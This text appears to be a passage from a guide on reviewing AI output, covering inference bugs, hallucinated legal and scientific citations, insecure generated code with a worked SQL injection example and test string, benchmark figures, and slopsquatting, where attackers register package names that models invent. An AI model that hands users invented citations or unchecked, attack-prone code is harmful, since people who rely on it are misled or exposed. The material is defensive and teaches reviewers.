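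In one of Gu and colleagues' cases, Google's Gemma 3 model was asked to total an order of sandwiches, crisps and biscuits with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On a reference system it correctly answered $29. On vLLM it calculated the same three amounts, $15, $3 and $2, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100. The cause, which developers took three months to find, was a setting that limited how much of the preceding text the model could use in all of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) instead of in five out of every six.

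None of the quick checks would flag that answer. A team can sometimes detect such a fault by rerunning a fixed set of questions with known answers, like the 100 questions suggested earlier for measuring a hallucination rate. Such a set would probably reveal a drop like Gemma 3's, which was nearly 30% on one benchmark. It would not reveal a fault like Anthropic's routing error at its start, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen by less than a point, and chance alone can change it by more than that.

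### When to retry and when to report a fault

One broken output justifies a retry. If bad luck in sampling ruins 2% of outputs, three independent attempts will all fail only 8 times in a million. Three failures in a row therefore suggest a persistent cause, such as a strange token in the prompt, a bad setting or a faulty server.

Retrying works best in a new conversation, because in the old one the model predicts from text that includes the gibberish. A new conversation may also reach a different server. During Anthropic's routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the previous message. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so a retry will often produce the same loop unless the user raises the temperature or rewords the request.

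Automatic retries need a limit because each one costs money. The user who reported the missing brace also found that the program calling GLM-5 could get stuck in a retry loop. Two retries are enough for most purposes.

After that, the user can send a simple, unrelated prompt. If the answer is fine, the original prompt or its settings probably caused the gibberish, though the fault may also be intermittent. If the answer is also gibberish, the provider's status page may already list an incident, and switching to another model is quicker than waiting.

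A fault is worth reporting when it persists after these steps, or when stray characters or broken syntax appear in answers to several unrelated prompts. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Examples from users helped the company isolate the causes. A useful report includes the prompt, the full output, the exact model name, the settings, and the time with its time zone, since a fault may affect only some servers for a few hours.

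A team that runs a model on its own servers has to find the fault itself. The usual method is to run the same prompt through a trusted reference system and find where the intermediate results first differ. Gu and colleagues automated this comparison. On 17 real faults, a single run of their system, which lists three suspected components, succeeded 80% of the time and cost about $30 per case.

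## Checking facts, quotations and citations

Coherent text can still contain false statements, and a reviewer has to find them by comparing the text with its sources. Court filings provide unusually good evidence of such errors, because the other side has a reason to look up every citation and the judge records the result. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects these decisions from around the world.

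The reviewer first splits the text into single claims and ranks them by the harm an error would do. They then check that each source exists and supports the claim, that any quotation is exact, and that the source is still current.

### Splitting and ranking the claims

Suppose a model cites an invented case in a letter to a landlord: "In *Marsh v. Oakley* (2016), the Court of Appeal held that a landlord must give two months' notice, because 'a home is not a hotel room', and the rule still applies." The sentence makes four claims under one citation, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

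| Claim | How to check it | What gets through otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The Court of Appeal decided *Marsh v. Oakley* in 2016 | Find the judgment in a court database | An invented case |
| It held that a landlord must give two months' notice | Read the judgment | A real case about something else |
| It contains the words "a home is not a hotel room" | Search the judgment for them | An invented or misattributed quotation |
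| The rule still applies | Look for later judgments and new laws | A rule that no longer holds |

A reviewer who treats the sentence as one item is likely to find the case and tick the sentence, leaving three claims unchecked. Splitting the sentence into separate claims also reveals any that have no source, which a reviewer working through a list of references can easily miss.

The reviewer ranks the claims by the harm that could follow if each one were false and somebody acted on it. If the notice period is wrong, a tenant may lose their home, while a wrong year for the judgment would only be embarrassing. A reviewer who checks the claims in the order they appear may run out of time before reaching the most important one.

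### Four checks on each source

The check that a cited source exists has to use something other than the model that supplied the citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

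Every detail of a reference has to match the source, because a false reference can be partly correct. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference, but the people listed as authors were all prominent researchers in the field who had not written the paper. Searching for the title alone would not have revealed the error.

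A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented, since the source may be unpublished or behind a paywall, or the citation may misspell its details. The same audit began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated after a cautious manual check. But if the reviewer can't find the source after a proper search, they must remove the citation.

Somebody has to read the relevant part of a source to check that it supports the claim. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the British barrister Matthew Lee therefore doubts that citation-checking tools can solve the problem on their own, although he expects them to help with obvious inventions. If the source doesn't support the claim, the claim needs another source or has to be deleted too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an American case, fake citations were deleted but the statements of law they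 had supported stayed in. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court called this a coverup.

For a quotation, the reviewer can search the source for a few distinctive words and then read the sentences around them. In a court decision, the words may come from a dissenting judge or from an argument the court goes on to reject. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course.

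A corrected draft needs the same checks as the first. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

The last check is whether the source is still current. A judgment can be real, relevant and accurately quoted even though a higher court has since overturned it. Some of Charlotin's cases involve out-of-date legal advice. A model's training data may contain far more text from the years when a rule applied than from the months since it changed. Lawyers look for later decisions in a citator, an index of the cases that cite an earlier one. Reviewers check whether a scientific paper has been retracted or corrected, and they check the version number of software documentation.

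### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer for the company Affable Avenue, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark claim by the toy company Flycatcher. Judge Katherine Polk Failla described what followed in her February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

Two days after Feldman filed his brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words quoted from them. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up a database subscription, and asked MacMull to check the new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

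Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, and his reply contained another false quotation. He attributed the words to the *Mata* decision, but they came from a law firm's article about it. Someone who searched the web for the words would have found them and might have stopped there, but they would have had to search the decision itself to find the error.

In August, while awaiting a hearing on these errors, Feldman submitted another brief. It cited two nonexistent decisions in a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. One of the page references leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a ruling about pet shops. He had meant a New York consumer case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly before. In his defence he produced a search result for a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, but that case had a different page reference and concerned credit reports. Searching for the name alone would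 not have caught the error, but looking up the page number or reading the case would have.

At the hearing, Feldman testified that his first brief had gone through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally ran the brief through AI again. He suggested that this review had introduced the errors. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself, and said he hadn't had time to visit a law library, where he could have used the standard databases. When Failla asked why a quarter of the cases he cited did not exist, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

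Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but did not believe the rest of this account, so the account is weak evidence of how well such checkers work. If the three rounds of checking took place and didn't cause the errors, they missed 14 invented cases in the brief. She also held that Feldman would have broken the rules even if the whole account were true, because lawyers must read the cases they rely on.

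Failla struck out the brief and entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which lost without a ruling on its arguments. The court will set the damages later. She also ordered MacMull to apply for his fees. She called the default judgment an extraordinary step and said she objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his citations and to admit what he had done, not to his use of AI. Most penalties are much lighter. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000.

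### What the court database records

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and he also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. In an article dated 23 November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) gives Charlotin's total as 2,334 cases.

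LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors by kind, and Legal Reader reported the results in *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Invented citations made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A reviewer who checked only whether each case exists could therefore miss nearly half of the errors. The share missed is probably higher, because a judge can discover an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that a brief misdescribes it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often involves false quotations and misstatements.

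People without a lawyer account for most of the American cases. By Vaquill's count on 12 October 2026, they were involved in 885 of 1,492, and lawyers in 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) found that 90% of the law firms in the cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms. This fits Feldman's account of a lawyer without access to the main databases, but it doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small.

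Output from tools made for lawyers still needs checking. Courts identified the tool in only 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. In about half of those 117, it was ChatGPT or another GPT model, and in 30 to 40 it was a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents. The tools have changed since then, so the figures may be out of date.

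The number of cases climbed steeply in 2025, peaked around the start of 2026 and has since declined. Legal Reader reports an acceleration, with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in the whole of 2025. Charlotin's quarterly figures for all countries fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. These findings are compatible because they compare different periods.

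Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article. Only 117 decisions in the database date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older. Even if all 33 belonged to the third quarter, that quarter's earlier count would still have been well below the second quarter's, so the fall is probably real. The fall also reflects old filings, as in *Flycatcher*, where the decision came more than seven months after the first brief.

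Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, because there are few cases "all things considered". The known cases may be a small share of all filings, but nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors. He also hasn't ruled out other explanations for the decline, such as lawyers checking more carefully after so many sanctions.

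Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found less improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT. The researchers gave eight generations of the model the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o did substantially better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o and invented 6.57% of its citations. If errors at that rate were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation (1 − 0.9343^20). The newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, but people who use free tools may not have the latest one.

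### Invented references in scientific papers

Fabricated references have also spread in published research. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Maxim Topaz and his colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four large databases. Of 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 that were fabricated. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. It was 57% higher in review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely, than in other papers.

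This method misses references with a real title and false authors, and Topaz considers the total an underestimate. Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and estimated a far larger total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That audit also covered preprints, which authors post before peer review. The two audits covered different material and used different methods, but both found a steep rise, so the rise is better established than either total.

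Reviewers at leading AI conferences missed such references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS 2025 accepted after three to five reviewers had assessed each one. The data come from GPTZero, which sells detection software and so has an interest in finding cases, although its staff checked each citation by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the events.

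Fabricated references are hard to spot because they look right. In the *Lancet* audit, they typically fitted the paper's topic, named real researchers and had plausible dates. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the auditors checked were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow subject.

arXiv, a large archive of preprints, now threatens a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain hallucinated sources or other signs of unchecked model output. Journals have done much less. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, adds that none of the few retractions and corrections dealt with the fake references. Another paper's bibliography is therefore not proof that a source exists, because its authors may have copied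 the reference without looking for the source.

Invented references may become rarer as people move to newer models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on tests in which the latest models almost never cited a nonexistent source. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and Topaz points out that many people use older models. Biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so any improvement will take time to appear in print. Reviewers would still encounter real sources that don't support the claim, which were already a more common fault than invented references in HalluHard when Claude Opus 4.5 could search.

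### How much a sample can miss

A reviewer with little time may be tempted to check a few citations at random. Suppose a text has N citations, of which k are false, and the reviewer checks n. The chance of missing every false one is

P(miss all) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For ten checks on Feldman's brief, this is C(46, 10)/C(60, 10), or 46/60 × 45/59 × … × 37/51, which comes to about 5%. If a text has 58 citations and only one is false, ten checks miss it with a probability of 48/58, or about 83%.

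| Citations checked | Chance of missing all: 14 false in 60 | 2 false in 58 | 1 false in 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 83% | 91% |
| 10 | 5% | 68% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 43% | 66% |
| 40 | practically 0% | 9% | 31% |

Random checks work well on a text with many fabrications, such as the urology paper, but badly on a text with only one. Texts with few fabrications are more common in research. Of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two. To have a 95% chance of finding one false citation among 58, the reviewer would have to check 56, so they might as well check them all.

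Even if all ten citations checked are correct, many of the others may be false. If a text has 60 citations and 14 are false, a random ten will all be correct about one time in 19. The result is therefore strong evidence only that the text's citations are more reliable than Feldman's. These figures assume that the reviewer picks the ten at random and recognises every false citation among them. Checking the first ten instead could miss far more, for example if the author wrote the opening by hand and had a model write the rest.

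Checking a sample of citations is more useful for rejecting a text than for accepting it. If one of the first few is invented, the reviewer can stop and send the draft back. Before accepting a text, the reviewer should confirm that every citation exists. This is usually quick, and an automatic checker can do part of it. Reading the sources takes longer, and if there isn't time to read them all, the reviewer should start with those that support the claims that would do the most harm if false. The author can then remove any claim that nobody had time to check, or mark it as unverified.

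## Checking generated code for security

The shop's leaking order page contains nothing false, so looking up facts won't reveal the leak. The reviewer has to send requests that the page should reject.

Functional tests rarely cover security, because people write them from the request, which describes what should work. For example, a functional test might check that a signed-in customer who searches for a lamp finds the one they bought. In a security test, the tester tries something forbidden, such as finding a lamp another customer bought, and the program passes only if the attempt fails. If the code is missing the line that blocks the forbidden search, the permitted search still works and the functional test still passes.

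### Two faults in the order search

Suppose a model writes this Python function for the order page. `db` is the database connection, `customer_id` is the signed-in customer's number, and `term` is what they typed into the search box.

```python
def search_orders(db, customer_id, term):
    query = "SELECT product FROM orders WHERE product LIKE '%" + term + "%'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
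```

The text in quotation marks is a query in SQL, a language for databases. It selects every product whose name contains the search term. A search for "lamp" finds lamps, so a functional test with one customer passes.

One fault is that the function never uses `customer_id`, so it searches everybody's orders. Adding an ownership check repairs this:

```python
    query = ("SELECT product FROM orders WHERE customer_id = " + str(customer_id)
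             + " AND product LIKE '%" + term + "%'")
```

Customers now see only their own orders as long as they type ordinary words. But the function still builds the query by joining strings, so the database can't tell the customer's text from the programmer's instructions. If customer 7 types `' OR 1=1 --`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT product FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7 AND product LIKE '%' OR 1=1 --%'
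```

The apostrophe ends the search text early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment. Since 1=1 is always true, every order meets the condition and the database returns them all. This attack is called SQL injection. The repair is to put a question mark in the query for each value and send the values separately:

```python
def search_orders(db, customer_id, term):
    query = "SELECT product FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND product LIKE ?"
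    return db.execute(query, (customer_id, "%" + term + "%")).fetchall()
```

The database now treats anything the customer types as text to look for. The function needs both fixes, because a query with question-mark placeholders but no ownership check would still search every customer's orders.

Two short tests expose the faults. Each starts with an empty database, and `add_order` saves an order.

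```python
def test_other_customers_orders_stay_hidden(db):
    add_order(db, customer_id=1, product="red lamp")
    add_order(db, customer_id=2, product="blue lamp")
    assert search_orders(db, 1, "lamp") == [("red lamp",)]

def test_search_term_is_only_text(db):
    add_order(db, customer_id=1, product="red lamp")
    add_order(db, customer_id=2, product="blue lamp")
    assert search_orders(db, 1, "' OR 1=1 --") == []
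```

The original function fails both tests, the half-repaired one fails only the second, and the final one passes both. The shop also required that a search for "O'Brien" work. The apostrophe causes an error in either of the joined queries, so a functional test with an awkward name can reveal an injection fault by accident.

These tests call the function directly, so they can't show where the page gets `customer_id`. If the page reads it from the web address, customer 1 can change the number to 2 and see customer 2's orders, even though the function is correct. The page has to take the number from the sign-in session. To check this, the reviewer signs in to the running page as customer 1, then tries customer 2's number and the web addresses of customer 2's orders.

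### How often working code is insecure

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on the server. It has 392 tasks, one for each combination of 28 applications and 14 programming frameworks. A program counts as correct if it passes the functional tests. The benchmark then runs real exploits (working attacks) against the program, which counts as secure only if none succeeds.

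*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the BaxBench leaderboard's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Opus 4.5 wrote correct programs in 86.2% of tasks and programs that were both correct and secure in 56.1%. An exploit therefore succeeded against about 35% of the programs that someone relying only on functional tests would have accepted.

In SusVibes, another benchmark, agents add features to large existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from the histories of open-source software. They found changes that had fixed a known vulnerability, went back to the version before each fix, and removed the vulnerable feature. An agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The project's older tests check that the new code works, and the tests that came with the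 fix check that it is secure. The researchers kept a task only if the vulnerable code passed the older tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both.

The agents used models from 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness wrote the most working features, with 57% of its solutions functionally correct. Only 11.8% of all its solutions were both correct and secure, so about four in five of the working ones were vulnerable.

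One of these solutions was for a function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. For an account without a usable password, the agent's code rejected the attempt immediately. The secure version first runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Both versions give the right answer, but an attacker who times the replies from the agent's version can work out which usernames exist. A functional test that checks only the answer can't detect this.

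SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely, so its scores don't estimate how often agents write ordinary features insecurely. They are more useful for comparing models. Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, runs a public leaderboard based on the benchmark, and Compagna (2026) reports its September scores.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
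|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Endor Labs' version of the test doesn't seem to be easier than the original. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.3% and 7.8%, slightly below its scores in the original study. Endor Labs estimates that its scores are uncertain by two to three points, so Astra and Fable 5.1 are close to a tie on security. The secure share of working code has roughly doubled since the 2025 models, but more than half of the best agents' working solutions still contain the vulnerability being tested.

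Veracode, which sells security scanners, has tested models since July 2025 on short coding tasks in four languages. The prompts don't mention security, and the models work without tools. In the October edition (Veracode, 2026), nearly all the code is syntactically valid, but the average security pass rate for 18 models is 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored highest, at 73% each.

Veracode presents this as a rise from 56% in July. But the 56%, from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), averages more than 100 models tested since the series began, so part of the rise may come from leaving out older models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026), Veracode also cautions that its failure rate is not the share of vulnerable code in real projects, where developers have other safeguards.

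### Which faults to look for

Models have become fairly good at avoiding SQL injection. The pass rate in Veracode's October edition is 84% for SQL injection and 87% for weak cryptography, but only 18% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection. In cross-site scripting, text that one person enters runs as a program in another person's browser. In log injection, an attacker enters text that creates false lines in a system's log. The four rates average about 50%, compared with 62% in the October ranking, so they probably cover more models than the ranking does.

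Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) describes a test of complete applications by the security company Theori. Agents using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic built 28 applications, in which SQL injection and cross-site scripting barely appeared. The agents usually sent values separately from the query without being told to. Missing ownership checks were more common, making up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large web content management system that agents had rewritten.

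A larger application has more places where an agent can forget the ownership check. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of restricting access correctly on each page, and the errors are independent. An application with 300 pages then has a 95% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99^300). Putting the check in a single function that every page has to use is safer and gives the reviewer less code to read.

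Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports a test in which the security company DryRun had three agents build two applications in 30 steps. DryRun's own review tool flagged at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30. The most widespread problem was broken access control, mainly in operations that changed or deleted data without requiring a sign-in.

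DryRun also found protections that the agents had written but not connected. Every application had code to limit how often a visitor could send requests, but no agent had used it. In the finished versions of one application, a multiplayer game, the sign-in check covered ordinary requests but not the live connection between players. A reviewer who searches such a program will find a sign-in check even though it doesn't cover every route, so they also have to try each route without signing in.

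Functional tests also miss passwords and secret keys written into the code. For example, an application may sign its sessions with a default key copied from a tutorial. The application works normally, but anyone who knows the key can forge a session and appear to be signed in. Exposed secrets accounted for nearly half of the critical findings in Theori's test.

The security of generated code also depends on the framework. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application in two frameworks, without security instructions, and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests with FastAPI and 73% to 75% with Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI applies automatically. The study covers only two code bases, but it gives a reason to check which protections a framework applies by default before asking a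 model to use it.

### What agents do differently when their code is secure

An agent's record of its work can give a reviewer some evidence about its code. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 166 working solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the SusVibes benchmark. They recorded whether the agent had identified a security risk and planned a response, added a protection to the code, and tested for a security problem. They then noted whether each step addressed the vulnerability that the benchmark tests for.

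Secure solutions more often included steps aimed at the right vulnerability. The correlation with passing the security tests was 0.29 for planning for that vulnerability, 0.47 for adding a protection against it and 0.20 for testing for it, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For security testing of any kind, the correlation was −0.19, so solutions with some security testing were slightly less likely to be secure. This may be because the agent tests more when a task is difficult. Whatever the reason, a reviewer shouldn't trust code just because the agent reports having run security tests, and should look at what those tests checked.

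These correlations don't prove that planning or testing made the code secure. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the steps, including its own, although it didn't see which solutions had passed.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model, on four kinds of task: writing features from ordinary requests, writing them with the risk named, identifying the risks in a request, and writing tests that distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. On new back-end tasks, this training raised the share of correct and secure solutions from 18.5% to 32.2%. A training set of similar size without the last two kinds of task raised it only to 24.1%. Neither training set improved security for features in existing projects, but a further round of training with detailed security hints raised the share there from 13.3% to 15.3%.

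The training carried over to some vulnerabilities that were not in the training data. On 78 SusVibes tasks with such vulnerabilities, the version trained with hints wrote code that was both correct and secure 19.2% of the time, up from 7.7% before training.

### Whether stating the requirements helps

The SusVibes and Veracode requests included no specific security requirements, so some of the faults may be specification failures. The BaxBench leaderboard shows how Claude Opus 4.5 performed when the prompt included more security guidance.

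| What the prompt said about security | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| Follow best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Avoid these weaknesses (the ones the exploits target) | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

Here a general reminder gave most of the benefit. The third prompt is unrealistic because its writer has to know in advance which attacks will follow.

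Telling the model about the risk helped less in the large projects of SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of vulnerability each task involved, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent first had to pick the likely types from a list, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

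Newer models gained more from separate security steps. Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* describes a study by the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov, commissioned by Checkmarx, which sells security tools. He gave four 2026 models 200 SusVibes-style tasks, and 24% to 36% of the solutions were correct and secure. A reminder to follow best practices added one to eight percentage points. Having the model list possible threats before writing code raised the range to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. In several cases, a model's planning notes included the right defence but the code left it out, so the code still needs testing even when the plan is good.

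Wang and colleagues wrote hints at four levels of detail for their training and found that naming the type of vulnerability barely improved security, while describing an attacker's input and how the program should respond helped more. The first sentence on the shop's list is this specific, because it names the order's web address as something a customer might enter.

Farinha tested whether a long list of security rules, chosen without seeing the tests, helps a model write secure code. For 28 BaxBench tasks in one framework, an agent selected suitable rules from a security manual and added them to the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each program once. The share of correct programs with no successful exploit rose from 17 of 26 (65%) to 18 of 21 (86%). But fewer programs were correct, and the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18 of 28.

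| Prompt | Correct and secure | Correct, but an exploit succeeded | Failed a functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security requirements | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Requirements from the manual | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| The weaknesses being tested | 23 | 4 | 1 |

Six programs passed functional tests without the manual's requirements but failed with them. Four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters when the test used "pass1", and another would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied. The other two contained ordinary mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid input.

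This result is better for a reviewer than the one extra success suggests. The number of working programs that an exploit could break fell from nine to three. The programs that failed instead failed visibly, and some needed only a better test. When a functional test fails after someone adds a security requirement, the reviewer should find out whether the code or the test is wrong, because loosening the code to pass the test may bring the vulnerability back.

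But the evidence is weak. In four of the 17 tasks where all the exploits ran on both versions, only the program written without the requirements was insecure. The reverse never happened. If the requirements made no difference, a split that lopsided would still occur one time in eight. Exploits also couldn't be completed on ten of the programs written with the requirements, compared with five of those written without, because the stricter programs rejected the inputs the attacks needed. Farinha wrote the manual and built the software that selects from it, and he alone judged why programs failed.

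A list of requirements can also have gaps. For one task, the software returned 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns that take extremely long to process, and the program was vulnerable to an attack that uses them.

Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training and rules for coding agents, similarly reports that vague instructions do little, while specific rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. It also rates the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna as less risky than Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Veracode ranks Opus 5.5 first. The two companies measure different things, and a shop can't judge from either ranking whether its own order page is safe.

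### Packages that an attacker could register

Programs usually rely on packages, which are libraries that developers download from public indexes such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can invent a package name just as it can invent a citation. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the error is obvious.

Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names that recur, and publish malicious packages under them. This is known as slopsquatting. A user who later gets one of these names in an answer can install the package without an error. Some packages run code during installation, so the attacker may be able to read files or passwords before the user's program starts.

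Finding the name in the index is therefore not enough. The reviewer needs to establish that the package is the one the program is supposed to use:

- Start from the official documentation of the framework or service, and follow its link to the package. A link supplied by the model may lead to the attacker's page.
- Compare the name character by character. An attacker may have registered a common misspelling or swapped a hyphen for an underscore.
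- Look at when the first version appeared, who maintains the package and whether its source code has a history. A package that is two weeks old and claims to be a standard tool is suspicious. Download counts are weaker evidence, since programs can inflate them.
- Ask whether the program needs the package at all. A few lines of ordinary code may replace it.
- Look up the version in a database of known vulnerabilities. A model may suggest an outdated one.
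- Record the exact version and its hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, so that later installations can't silently fetch something else.

An agent that can install packages may do so before anyone has read its code. It should need a person's approval for each new package, or work in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data. Packages often depend on other packages, so the reviewer has to check the full list that the installer proposes, not only the packages named in the program.

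### An order for the checks

1. Check the packages before installing or running anything, because a malicious one can do harm immediately.
2. Write down who may see, change and delete what. For the order page, the first sentence of the shop's list is a start, but somebody also has to decide what staff may do.
3. Search the code and its settings for passwords, keys and default secrets. Replace any real key that has been exposed, since deleting it from the current version leaves it in older copies.
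4. Run the functional tests. A page that refuses every request would pass the security tests too.
5. Try each forbidden action on the running program, first without signing in and then as the wrong customer. Include the routes that are easy to forget, such as order addresses, downloads and live connections.
6. Enter text that could act as code wherever the program accepts input, including `' OR 1=1 --` in the search box. Check that the program treats it as text both when it searches and when it displays the result.
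7. Run a security scanner, which can cover far more code than a person but also raises false alarms.
8. Have someone who understands security read the parts that handle sign-in, permissions, payments and personal data. If nobody on the team can do this, the program shouldn't handle real customers' data yet.
9. Repair the faults, add a test for each one, and run all the functional and security tests again. An agent asked to fix a search that fails on "O'Brien" may rewrite the query and drop the ownership check.

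## Checking generated code for scale

An order page that is quick with 100 orders but stalls with a million can pass every functional and security test, because those tests use only a handful of orders. A reviewer has to test the page with far more orders to find the fault.

Performance is how fast a program responds, and how much memory it uses, under a given load. Scalability is whether it still behaves acceptably as the load grows, through more data or more simultaneous users. A page that takes three seconds to load with either 100 orders or a million performs badly but scales well, while the shop's page performs well with few orders but scales badly.

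*GitReq* (Kamal, Kabir and Islam, 2026) applies this distinction to 6,302 requirements that developers wrote on GitHub. Performance accounts for 23.9% of them and scalability for only 2.5%. Part of the gap arises because the search relied on labels, and few projects label anything "scalability". The gap still suggests that people seldom write down how a program should handle growth.

### Why a small test finds nothing

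Even tests designed to measure speed often use too little data. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular efficiency benchmarks with a total of 1,538 tasks. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. Le's team ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's own inputs, and the second was measurably faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

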